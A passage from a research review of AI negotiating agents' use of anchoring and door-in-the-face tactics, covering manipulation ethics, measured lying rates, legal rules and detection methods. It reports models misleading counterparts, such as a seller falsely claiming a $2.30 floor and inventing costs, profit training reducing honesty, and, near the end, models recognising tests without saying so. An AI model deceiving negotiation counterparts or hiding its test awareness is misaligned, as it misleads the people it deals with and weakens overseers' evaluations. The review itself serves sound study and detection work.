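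The longer list added about twenty strategies at once, including reciprocity, scarcity and time pressure, so those gains can't be attributed to door-in-the-face. The measure of success also suits the technique poorly, because Nozue and colleagues counted a conversation as successful when the donor clearly intended to donate, whatever the amount. A persuader that asked for $2 and settled for ten cents would score as well as one that got the full $2.

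People seem to use door-in-the-face rarely in the PersuasionForGood conversations. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label 10,600 messages written by the human persuaders. The main labelling model found 17 cases of door-in-the-face and 45 of foot-in-the-door. Seventeen cases were too few to test whether door-in-the-face went with larger or more frequent donations. The count is also rough, because each message got only one label and door-in-the-face takes at least two messages. The types of strategy used in a conversation barely predicted whether the other person donated.

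Models also persuade when nobody has asked them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied five models in simulated everyday conversations and found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of the 7,657 replies. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of replies and framing in 34.3%. None of the six most common techniques involves a series of requests. But people in these conversations wanted information or advice, and the models weren't asking them for anything, so they had no large request to retreat from.

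None of these studies isolates the door-in-the-face effect. To do that, an experiment would have to compare a model that makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one with the same model making only the smaller request.

### When the model receives the request

Jordan ran that comparison on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After refusing a large request, four of Anthropic's five models granted a smaller one more often than when they received it on its own, by 14 to 37 percentage points. The fifth and one leading model each from OpenAI and Google granted it less often, by 16 to 23 points. The other two showed no clear change. The increases came from one narrow type of request and did not appear with refusals drawn from public benchmarks. A model's response to the technique also doesn't indicate whether it would use the technique on a person.

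### Controls that would identify the tactic

In most donation tasks, a transcript with a large request, a refusal and a smaller request would not show whether the large request was a real goal or a set-up for the smaller one. Chen and colleagues told their models to get as much as possible of the donor's $2, so a model that asked for $2 and then settled for $1 would have been trying to get the $2. To separate the two, researchers could reward the model fully for a £1 donation and give it nothing extra for a larger one. The Craigslist buyer that Hua and colleagues trained had a reward of this kind. A fundraising model that opened by asking for £5 would then gain no more from a "yes" than from a £1 donation, so the most likely reason for asking would be the effect on the next request.

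Showing that the technique works would take a separate experiment, in which researchers randomly assign donors to hear either the £1 request alone or a £5 request and then, if they refuse, the £1 request. Both groups should get the same facts about the charity and messages of similar length. Otherwise the longer conversation might do better just because it contains more information.

Jordan's experiment suggests two further controls. One starts the conversation with a harmless question, to test whether any earlier exchange changes the answer. The other has the target first refuse a large request on an unrelated subject, to test whether refusing anything at all has the same effect. With human donors, it would also help to mention that some people give £5, without asking the donor for that amount. If that worked as well as a refused request, contrast or anchoring would be enough to explain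 the result.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Asking a harmless question first made all nine of Jordan's models less likely to grant the request. If Jordan had compared door-in-the-face only with the harmless question, and not with a direct request, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine.

Researchers also need to count the donors who accept the large request. Suppose 40 of 100 people would give £1 if asked directly. Another 100 similar people are first asked for £5. Ten agree, and 36 of the 90 who refuse then give £1. If the ten who agreed, the most generous of the group, would all have given £1 when asked directly, only 30 of the other 90 would have done so. In that case, asking for £5 first persuaded six more of them. Comparing only the percentages would hide this effect, because 36 of 90 is also 40%.

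Comparing the money raised would mislead in the other direction. The charity gets £86 from the second group and £40 from the first. Of the extra £46, £40 comes from ten people who gave £5 instead of £1 without first refusing a request. Door-in-the-face accounts for the remaining £6.

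## When an extreme opening counts as manipulation

A fundraiser who asks for £5 only because she expects a refusal is misleading the donor about what she wants. A seller who asks $700 for a bicycle and hopes for $560 may just be haggling. Both name a figure they don't expect to get in order to change what the other person does. Whether either is manipulating anyone depends on what manipulation does to a person's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about that.

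### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Manipulation usually means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition works well for cognitive biases, which people rarely notice in themselves, but badly for nagging and guilt trips. The victim of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is going on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out.

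Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but hardly any prices, since a buyer who hears "$700" still thinks about whether to pay it. A looser reading would count every non-rational influence as manipulation, including dressing up for a job interview.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers a more usable test, on which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this as a trickery account because the manipulator tricks the target into a faulty mental state, which need not be a false belief.

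Nagging and emotional blackmail work by making it unpleasant to say no rather than by trickery, so some philosophers treat pressure as a second form of manipulation. Noggle tries to unite the two in the more recent "Mistake Account" (2025), in which trickery induces a faulty state of mind and pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement.

### Five cases

The table applies the two accounts that fit prices best to five cases. The last case compares the same opening offer made to two people.

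| Case | Hidden influence? | Trickery? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller asks $700 and says nothing else | Only if the number shifts the buyer's judgement unnoticed | Only if the seller wants the buyer to misjudge the bicycle |
| The seller calls $700 "fair" | More likely, because the word hides a motive | Yes, if the seller doesn't believe it |
| A buyer falsely says "I can go no higher" | Yes, if the seller believes it | Yes |
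| A fundraiser makes a decoy request | Yes | Yes |
| The seller asks a novice and a professional for $700 | Yes for the novice, doubtful for the professional | The same attempt in both cases |

In the earlier bicycle example, the high opening gained the seller $60 because the buyer met the seller halfway, and it could gain another $10 by raising the buyer's counteroffer. The buyer can see the first effect but not the second, so on Susser and colleagues' account at most $10 of the gain comes from manipulation. On Noggle's account, whether the opening is manipulative depends on the seller's aim. It is manipulative if the seller wants the high price to distort the buyer's attention by directing it to the new tyres and away from the bent wheel, but not if the seller only wants room to come down.

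A seller who calls a price "fair" gives the buyer a reason to accept it. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and a seller who doesn't believe the price is fair is doing that. But fairness is hard to check, because it depends partly on the most the buyer would pay. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of misleading talk from a simulated sale, in which a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a floor of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". That price was 51% above the seller's floor, but if the buyer's ceiling was $2.61, it was also halfway between the two limits.

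"I can go no higher" is a statement about the speaker's limit, and it was false when the profit-trained buyer said it at $30 with $56 to spend. A false statement like this is meant to mislead, so it is trickery even if the seller sees through it.

The decoy request is the clearest case of manipulation, although every word of it may be true. The donor thinks the fundraiser wanted £5 and gave something up by asking for £1 instead. She gave up nothing, so any obligation the donor feels to meet her halfway is unwarranted. Guilt over the first refusal may add pressure. If the fundraiser had really wanted £5, the same words would have been an honest request followed by an honest compromise.

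The professional buyer knows why sellers ask for $700 but may not notice the number's effect. Orr and Guthrie found that first numbers still correlate with outcomes among people with professional experience. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which could mean either an attempt the target doesn't recognise or an effect the target doesn't notice. The seller manipulates only the novice under the first reading, but may be manipulating both buyers under the second. Most of the disagreement about whether anchoring counts as manipulation is about which reading to use.

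### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts assume a manipulator with aims and beliefs. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four properties that researchers could hope to measure in a machine: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a single definition, because each has counterexamples.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The buyers trained to get low prices had an incentive to open low. An off-the-shelf model may never have been rewarded for haggling, and may open high because people in its training text do. Carroll and colleagues mention such imitation as a source of manipulation that no designer intended, so a harmless training objective gives only some assurance that a model won't manipulate.

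A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread wrote privately that it would open high "to anchor, then concede slowly". The experiment required every agent to write down a strategy before each message, so the note may describe a standard haggling plan that the model would have followed anyway, but it still counts as planning.

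The prices in the same experiment suggest the opposite. Some agents knew the counterpart's limit while the counterpart had only a rough idea of theirs, which is ideal for anchoring. On average, these agents opened by claiming about 80% of the surplus, an offer the other side could have accepted. Agents that didn't know the counterpart's limit opened beyond it in 66% of cases as buyers and 71% as sellers. When both sides knew both limits, only 5–7% of openings went beyond the counterpart's limit. Many extreme openings by off-the-shelf models therefore seem to come from not knowing the other side's limit rather than from a plan to distort its judgement.

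Manipulation may not require intent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Klenk sees it as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the influencer wants. That description fits an agent trained only on price fairly well, because its training rewards whatever number gets a better price, whether or not the number gives the buyer any information about the bicycle.

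Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues warn that if researchers measure it by asking people whether they are aware, the question itself can prompt a "yes".

Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Whether the seller's opening harmed the buyer who pays $560 for the bicycle depends on what would have happened otherwise. The buyer is $60 worse off than after a moderate opening, but $40 better off than with no deal. By the first comparison, all successful haggling harms somebody, since each dollar one side gains is lost by the other. Harm alone therefore can't separate manipulation from ordinary bargaining.

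Manipulation is easier to identify when the buyer would have done better to walk away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one seller to maximize profit until its average price was above the buyer's ceiling. These buyers could have bought the same goods elsewhere for less, so they lost money relative to both their ceiling and the outside price.

### The argument for bluffing

Even if an extreme opening is manipulative, it may not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of misdirection in sport, which seems to need no excuse. Albert Carr made the best-known argument of this kind for business in a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article that compared business to poker. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes his claim that most bluffing in business "might be regarded simply as game strategy".

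Applied to opening offers, the argument has three premises.

1. Both sides expect it. Someone who haggles knows that the first price isn't the last.
2. A price is a proposal, not an assertion. "$700" can't be false in the way that "this bicycle has never been in a crash" can.
3. The counterpart can refuse, make a counteroffer or leave.

If all three hold, the buyer has in effect agreed to play, nobody has told a lie, and the choice remains the buyer's own.

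Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) provide some evidence for the first premise. They asked people to rate how appropriate various negotiating tactics were. People rated one group of tactics, which the researchers called traditional competitive bargaining, as more acceptable than misrepresentation or false promises. This group includes making an opening demand far greater than what one hopes to settle for.

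Lawyers' professional rules support the second premise. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to third parties. Comment 2, as it appears in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), excludes certain statements from this category under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". These ordinarily include estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

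The comment covers more than a bare price. It would ordinarily excuse calling $700 a fair price, because that is an estimate of value, and probably also saying "I can go no higher". The Texas version is more explicit about the second statement. According to the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020), people may view a party's supposed intentions about a settlement "merely as negotiating positions". A false claim about the bicycle's history is not protected, and under comment 1, neither is a partly true but misleading statement that amounts to a false one.

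These rules show what one profession tolerates among people who negotiate for a living, but not that the same conduct is harmless to everyone else. Carr's argument has a similar gap. As *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* outlines it, he argues that such practices are morally legitimate because business people accept them and need them to succeed. But a practice can be common and profitable and still be wrong. It is also doubtful that AI agents need these practices. Project Deal found no detectable benefit from aggressive instructions, and in the MIT competition warm agents earned more overall in negotiations with several issues.

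### Three replies

The first premise fails wherever people don't expect to haggle. A shopper who asks a store's chatbot for a price may take the answer as information, as they would a price tag. Donors don't usually expect bluffing in a charity appeal. The buyer's knowledge matters more than the seller's habits, so a high opening offer is easier to excuse when the buyer is a professional purchaser than when they are buying for the first time. An agent that can't tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with can't assume that the buyer has accepted bluffing as part of the negotiation.

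Scale is another difference from poker. A person who bluffs at a market stall meets a few dozen buyers a day, while an agent can try the same opening on every visitor to a website, and its developer can measure which number works on which kind of customer. Carroll and colleagues expect systems that can influence people using few resources to have an incentive to do so more often. Scale may also weaken the tactic, because buyers who keep seeing inflated prices learn to give them less weight. The harm would then fall mainly on people who hadn't learned this, and asking prices would become less informative for everyone.

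The third reply is that a buyer whose idea of a reasonable price has already shifted is still free to refuse, but is less likely to see why they should. Anchors influence people even when they have good reason to resist. In the wheel of fortune experiment, paying participants for accuracy didn't shrink the effect. This reply has limits, because Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments showed that a buyer who knows to concentrate on their own target has a defence.

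The argument for bluffing is therefore strongest when both negotiators are experienced and the opening offer is only a number. It is weaker when the other party is a novice, and weaker still when the seller adds a claim the buyer can't check. It doesn't cover the decoy request to a donor, because that depends on the donor not recognizing the tactic.

### How often bargaining models lie

The second premise would cover most of what models do if they only named high prices. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested whether they do more than that. Five off-the-shelf models haggled with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's price,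 they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations both sides knew each other's limits, in some only one side did, and in the rest neither did.

GPT-5.2, given the messages and the true limits, then scored how honest each agent had been about its own limit. A 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim that was technically true, 2 withholding information, and 3 or 4 increasing openness. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role, so misleading the other side was normal.

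Outright lies were rarer, but the measured rate depends on which model did the judging. When the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 negotiated as the better-informed side, the GPT-5.2 judge found lies in 4–7% of its ratings, while GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, found them in 10–25%. A third judge, Claude Fable 5, was even stricter about sellers, though on a smaller sample.

One of the researchers also scored 20 negotiations by hand and gave harsher scores on average than any of the three models. In the 12 negotiations where GPT-5.2 differed sharply from both other models, the researcher's score matched Claude Fable 5's nine times and GPT-5.2's twice. This suggests that the higher rates are closer to how a person would judge the conversations, but the evidence is thin because only one person scored them and the sample deliberately included many disagreements.

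The bread seller shows why the judges disagree. Its floor was $1.32, the price it could get elsewhere. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The claim about $2.30 was false by almost a dollar, but lawyers' conventions would probably excuse it as a negotiating position. They wouldn't excuse the claim about costs. However, the published instructions don't include the cost of flour, so the model seems to have invented the cost rather than misreported it.

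Misleading each other doesn't seem to have helped the models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the seller and knew the buyer's limit, but the buyer didn't, it took only 29% of the surplus. When the researchers removed all messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the better-informed seller did better, and the better-informed buyer did about the same. Misleading messages without a clear benefit are what one would expect if the models were imitating how people haggle.

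Training a model for profit made it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that depended only on its share of the surplus and gave no bonus for deception. The untrained model's honesty score averaged about 2. Training lowered the score by about 0.35 points for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for sellers, depending on the training method.

Part of this drop may reflect higher prices rather than less truthful wording. In a published example involving a bag of salt, the untrained seller offered "a fair price", asked for $5.50 and scored 2. After training, the seller said it was looking for "a fair price that benefits both parties", asked for $7.00 and scored 0. The seller's minimum was $4.52 and the buyer's maximum was $6.17. The judge also saw a second round of messages that wasn't published, so the price may not fully explain the lower score.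 If it does, the judge treated calling a high opening offer "fair" as a lie, and whether it is one is the point in dispute.

The evidence is also mixed on whether trained buyers gained by talking. One buyer, facing a seller that didn't know the buyer's limit, got prices below an even split by 22% of the bargaining range when it could send messages, but by only 1% when it couldn't. Another, trained by a slightly different method, got prices about 15% below with or without messages.

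Models can also mislead a buyer without making a false statement. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a test in which a model sells a used truck with an oil leak and vibrating brakes to a buyer who asks about faults. The model often deceives the buyer by disclosing selectively, playing a fault down or giving vague reassurance rather than lying outright. Counting only outright lies will therefore undercount deception, especially about the goods.

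### What the law and company rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but the conditions are demanding. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

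A bare opening of $700 for a bicycle almost certainly falls outside the ban, because haggling is a common commercial practice, the technique may not be deceptive, and $60 isn't significant harm. A false claim that pushes someone into a house or a loan they can't afford comes much closer to being banned. It is less clear whether the ban covers an agent that overcharges a million people by a few dollars each. The Act mentions harm to groups, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that small harms to one user can add up over time, but neither point settles whether small losses to many people amount to significant harm.

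The word "purposefully" leaves open whose purpose counts. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a paper on the draft law, suggest considering the system's own incentives, intent and covertness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* also considers the aims of the designer, the product or the user, and the effects they could have foreseen. This matters because the purpose behind an opening offer can have different sources. A participant in Project Deal told his agent to lowball, so the purpose was his. If a company rewards an agent only for price and the agent learns to bluff, nobody may have intended the bluff, but the company could foresee it from the training studies.

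AI companies' rules for their own models can be stricter than the law. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but it doesn't represent that party's interests. Technically true but misleading statements also count as deception. By these standards, Claude may open high for its principal but shouldn't claim a floor of $2.30 when the real one is $1.32.

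Claude Opus 4.7 did this with the bread. A possible defence is that the constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, and the model was playing a baker in a simulation. That defence wouldn't cover an agent selling a real person's belongings to someone who believed what it said.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In the 2025 versions, the rule against lying is mainly about misleading the user. In a negotiation, the user is normally the party the model represents, so the rule protects the other party less directly.

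### When the counterpart is a model

In nearly all the bargaining experiments, the recipient of an extreme opening was another model. Whether that model was manipulated depends on whether a model can have the beliefs, emotions and awareness that the philosophical accounts refer to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues avoid the issue by calling words such as "lying" and "believing" metaphorical. Carroll and colleagues define covertness by what a human fails to notice, so a conversation between two models involves no covertness unless a person is affected.

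Models behave as though they can be misled. One of the profit-trained sellers raised the untrained buyer's trust by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The Craigslist buyers in Takenami and colleagues' simulations gave up more money when the seller had instructions to anchor. Whether anything in the buyer was deceived doesn't matter for predicting prices.

Susser and colleagues distinguish the economic harm of manipulation from its harm to autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions for their own reasons. If a seller's agent anchors a buyer's agent and the buyer pays $60 more, the buyer can complain of economic harm but not of harm to their autonomy, because they never heard the high number and it didn't affect their reasoning.

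A lie is different, because someone who lies to a company's purchasing clerk has lied to the company, and replacing the clerk with a model doesn't seem to change that. The principal may also come to believe the lie. If the buyer's agent passes on a false claim that the seller can't go below $2.30, and the buyer approves the purchase on that basis, the lie has influenced a person's decision.

The excuse that both sides expect bluffing is also weaker when one side is a consumer. Two firms that send agents to negotiate have a fair idea of what those agents will do, and can choose models that resist bluffing. A consumer who asks an assistant to buy a bicycle may not know that the assistant will face a bluffing seller, or how easily it will concede. Project Deal's participants barely noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices.

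## How to detect the tactics

An evaluator needs more evidence than the opening price to tell whether a seller is using a tactic, quoting an honest valuation or guessing badly.

The table compares the main methods, from least to most demanding. Some establish what the agent did, some its effect on the other side, and some its purpose.

| Method | What it can establish | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
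| Offer logs | Behaviour | A seller that misjudged the market, or started high to find out what buyers would pay |
| Labelled dialogue | Behaviour, including what the agent said | Stock haggling phrases, or words the agent was only passing on |
| Experiment that varies the opening offer | Effect | A higher price that comes from splitting the difference, not anchoring |
| Experiment that varies what the agent knows | Purpose, indirectly | An agent that uses the information to demand more, with no anchoring |
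| Private reasoning and internal activity | Purpose, if the signal really drives the offer | A stock phrase about anchoring, or a detector that reacts to the topic |

### Offer logs

An evaluator can compare an opening offer with the seller's limit, its target and the market price. Suppose the bicycle seller's floor is $400, its target is $560 and similar bicycles sell for $520. An opening of $700 is then 75% above the floor, 25% above the target and 35% above the market price. The comparison with the floor means little, because every seller wants more than its floor. The market comparison shows that the price is high, but the seller may not know that. The target is the most useful comparison, provided the agent recorded it before making an offer, because it shows what the agent was aiming for.

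Later offers add more evidence. These three sellers all open at $700:

| Recorded target | Successive prices | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $690 | $700, $695, $690 | The seller thinks the bicycle is worth about that much |
| $560 | $700, $640, $590, $560 | The seller planned to come down |
| $560 | $700, $580, $650 | The seller lost track of its own offers |

One extreme opening is weak evidence of a tactic. Suppose 20 of 100 selling agents make extreme openings as a tactic, and do so 90% of the time. The other 80 make them 30% of the time because they misjudge the market. If every agent opened once, 18 tactical agents and 24 mistaken ones would make extreme openings, so the chance that any one of these openings is a tactic is only 43%. Three in a row from the same agent would raise the chance to 87%, but only if the mistakes were independent, which they would not be if, for example,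 an agent had an outdated price list and was wrong every time.

A record of the seller's target price helps distinguish a tactic from a mistake, because an outdated price list would raise both the target and the opening offer. If only 5% of mistaken agents opened 25% above their own target, one such opening would mean an 82% chance of a tactic. A schedule of concessions written in advance would be stronger evidence. Even then, the seller may only have wanted room to come down, without planning to change the buyer's idea of the price.

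Reversed concessions are harder to interpret. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes buyers, especially smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, that made an offer and then a lower one, apparently by mistake. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found reversals that could be deliberate. In six-message negotiations, the fifth message was the last chance to make an offer, which the other side could only accept or reject. When GPT-5.1 knew the other side's limit and made an offer in that message, it demanded more than in its previous proposal 76.5% of the time.

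Researchers can also reduce the concessions to a single score. Shah and colleagues calculate a rigidity index from their fitted curves:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

Here a is how quickly the offers change and T is the number of turns. A score near 1 means the concessions came in a short burst, and a score near 0 means they were spread out. People scored 0.64 to 0.72, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer. The negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, which leaves few offers for fitting a curve with four parameters, so the raw list of offers is probably more reliable evidence.

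Logs are also a poor guide to how much an opening offer affected the outcome. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, buyers' opening quantities correlated very strongly with their final quantities, but mostly because demand differed between buyers.

### Labelled dialogue

Offer logs leave out what the agents said. To study the messages at scale, researchers use a model judge, a language model that tags the tactics in each message according to written definitions.

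In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) built a judge for messages in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. The judge answers eight yes-or-no questions about each message, such as whether the sender apologises, reassures the other player or gives reasons for a move. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages as a standard. Their agreement averaged 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

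The judges agreed moderately with this standard, and more closely than crowd workers did. Adding definitions to the judges' instructions helped, and adding examples helped most. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments but much lower for personal thoughts.

Li and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa, a more common measure, can look misleadingly low when a tactic is rare. But AC1 can look misleadingly high in the same situation. Suppose a tactic appears in 5% of messages and a judge never tags it. The judge still agrees with the experts on 95% of messages, so it scores about 0.95 on AC1, though its kappa is 0. Extreme openings would be rare among all messages because an opening offer happens once per negotiation. An evaluator should therefore also measure what share of the real cases the judge caught.

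The Diplomacy judge couldn't detect anchoring. None of its eight labels covers it, and the judge evaluates one statement at a time, while a planned series of concessions spans several. It couldn't detect door-in-the-face for the same reasons. Shah and colleagues labeled 34% of GPT-4o-mini's strategies and 18% of people's as "Anchoring & Gradual Concession". But GPT-4o-mini's median house sale was at the seller's minimum price, so we can't tell much from the label about whether the tactic worked.

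Tags can be misleading about a tactic's effect, as the Diplomacy results show. All eight tactics correlated with gaining territory, but players who wrote more also used every tactic more. In a regression that controlled for length, four of the eight tactics had negative coefficients.

Manipulation is harder to label because people also disagree about it. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five annotators looked for mental manipulation in dialogues and reached a kappa of only 0.429. They found shaming and anger easier to label than denial or feigned innocence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators gave the same manipulation rating, on a five-point scale, to 6 of 17 conversations. A model judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that misleading statements produced the least agreement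 of any category among both human and model judges. This is a problem for studying negotiation because much of the doubtful talk in haggling is misleading without being plainly false.

The way a judge is checked also affects how accurate it looks. Petrova and colleagues had an expert review 100 of their persuasion labels, and the expert accepted 84. But the three models they used as judges chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of messages. Agreeing with a proposed label is easier than choosing one independently, so the 84% probably overstates the judge's accuracy. *CogManip* (2026) used a judge to score 13,000 conversations for 15 manipulation strategies, then used those scores to choose 300 for people to check. It's hard to tell from that sample how much the judge missed in the rest.

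Judges are more reliable for comparing groups than for deciding about a single conversation. Petrova and colleagues used three models to identify guilt appeals. One model found them in 104 conversations, but all three agreed on only 16. Even so, guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations under each model's labels. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw the same pattern with honesty scores in haggling. Two judges ranked 16 experiments almost identically (a correlation of 0.979), but a human rater gave the same score as the main judge only 27% of the time.

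Judges also need the facts. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), model judges were good at spotting manipulation on factual questions but failed when they couldn't see the source material. Similarly, a judge that doesn't know the seller's floor can't tell whether "I can't go below $2.30" is a lie. A judge that read only the words would also miss what happened in a trade of goods described by Erdogan and colleagues, where GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%.

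A detector can also raise false alarms when it has too little context. According to *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a detector of propaganda techniques may flag language that a text merely relays. A similar detector could flag a buyer's agent for telling its principal "the seller calls this a final offer", although the agent is only reporting what the seller said.

### Changing what the agent knows

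Researchers can measure the effect of an opening offer by setting it themselves. In the *MERIT Feedback* experiments, a seller started at either $550 or $520 for a camera, and the higher start generally led to a higher final price. This doesn't show why an agent would choose the higher number.

Purpose needs a different experiment, in which the agent's limit, target and instructions stay the same and only its information changes. Three idealised bicycle sellers would respond differently:

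| What the seller knows | Seller that quotes its own valuation | Seller that misjudges the buyer's ceiling | Seller that uses a high opening as a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the buyer | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| The buyer's ceiling is $600 | $700 | $600 or less | $700 |
| The ceiling is $600, and the seller can make only one offer | $700 | $600 or less | $600 or less |

The last row matters because an opening offer can't influence later offers if there aren't any. The evaluator could also tell the seller that similar bicycles sell for $520, which should lower an honest but mistaken valuation. To distinguish anchoring from leaving room to come down, the evaluator could tell the seller that a program has fixed the buyer's counteroffers in advance. Anchoring would then be pointless, but a high opening would still leave room for concessions.

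Miceli-Barone and colleagues come closest to this design, though they drew new limits for each negotiation and compared averages. They put offers on a scale where 0 is the agent's own limit and 1 is the other side's. When both sides knew both limits, buyers and sellers opened at 0.88 on average. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened at about 1.29 as buyers and 1.46 as sellers. This fits the seller in the table that misjudges the ceiling.

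Misjudgement only partly explains the opening offers, because the agents knew the range in which the other side's limit could fall. They typically opened about a fifth of the way in from the end that favoured them. The bread seller, for example, knew that the buyer's ceiling was between $2.35 and $3.50, and it asked for $3.20, which is above the range's midpoint of about $2.93. The seller didn't know that the true ceiling was $2.64, which explains why it overshot, but not why it asked for more than the midpoint.

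Erdogan and colleagues kept the same markets and changed only what the agents knew about each other. In one experiment with ten models, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. Some groups knew only how the other traders ranked by value or cost, while other groups knew the exact figures. In all ten models, sellers asked for prices further above their costs when they had the exact figures. With Claude Opus 5.5, so many trades failed that the group's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

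The sellers clearly used the information, but their prices couldn't have been anchors because nobody could respond to them. An evaluator who treated any reaction to information as anchoring would have been wrong about all ten models. The direction of the reaction isn't a reliable sign of anchoring either, because informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments opened slightly less aggressively.

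### A test for door-in-the-face

For a donation request, the evaluator can fix the goal beforehand by using the reward suggested earlier, which gives no extra credit for donations above £1. The agent may make two requests. In one version of the test, the same donor hears both. In the other, the second request goes to a new donor who knows nothing about the first conversation. The agent knows which version it is in.

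A decoy request for £5 helps the agent only if the same donor hears the next request, because a new donor has refused nothing and sees no concession. Suppose the agent opens with £5 in 60 of 100 conversations when the donor stays the same, and in 10 of 100 when the donor changes. The difference would suggest that most of the £5 requests were meant to be refused. An agent that wanted larger gifts, even though it got no credit for them, would ask for £5 about equally often in both cases.

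Removing the second request altogether would be a weaker test, because an agent with only one chance has a good reason to ask for less, even if it sincerely wanted £5. No published experiment of this kind seems to have used a model as the fundraiser.

### Private reasoning

Some agents write down a plan before they speak. The bread seller's plan to open high "to anchor" is the most direct evidence of intent in any of the bargaining studies. The buyer in the same negotiation also planned to open low to anchor, but its $1.50 offer was above the seller's minimum of $1.32, so the seller could have accepted it. Searching the plans for the word "anchor" would find this buyer, which a search for extreme opening offers would miss.

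An agent's private reasoning isn't always accurate. The profit-trained buyer that Liu and colleagues studied called its $30 offer "a strong pressure point" in its private reasoning, which suggests a deliberate tactic. It also wrote that $30 was well above the seller's cost. This was true, but the buyer had no access to the cost, so it was stating a guess as fact.

Comparing agents' private notes with their public messages can reveal more than either alone. Liang and Xu's classifier compared them across 13,023 turns and flagged agents for hiding how profitable a deal was in 14.1% of turns, inventing constraints in 9.4% and falsely calling an offer final in 0.7%. No human annotators validated these figures or the same classifier's labels for fairness claims.

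A better test would change the reasoning and see whether the offer changes. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserting or removing models' reasoning about being in a test changes how often they take covert actions. An evaluator could likewise delete "open high to anchor" from a seller's notes. If the seller still asked for $3.20, the note probably didn't produce the price.

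The absence of a written plan is weak evidence that a model isn't using these tactics, because it can open high out of habit or leave its reason out of a short note. The same paper describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised more than it wrote down. When asked afterwards, it identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

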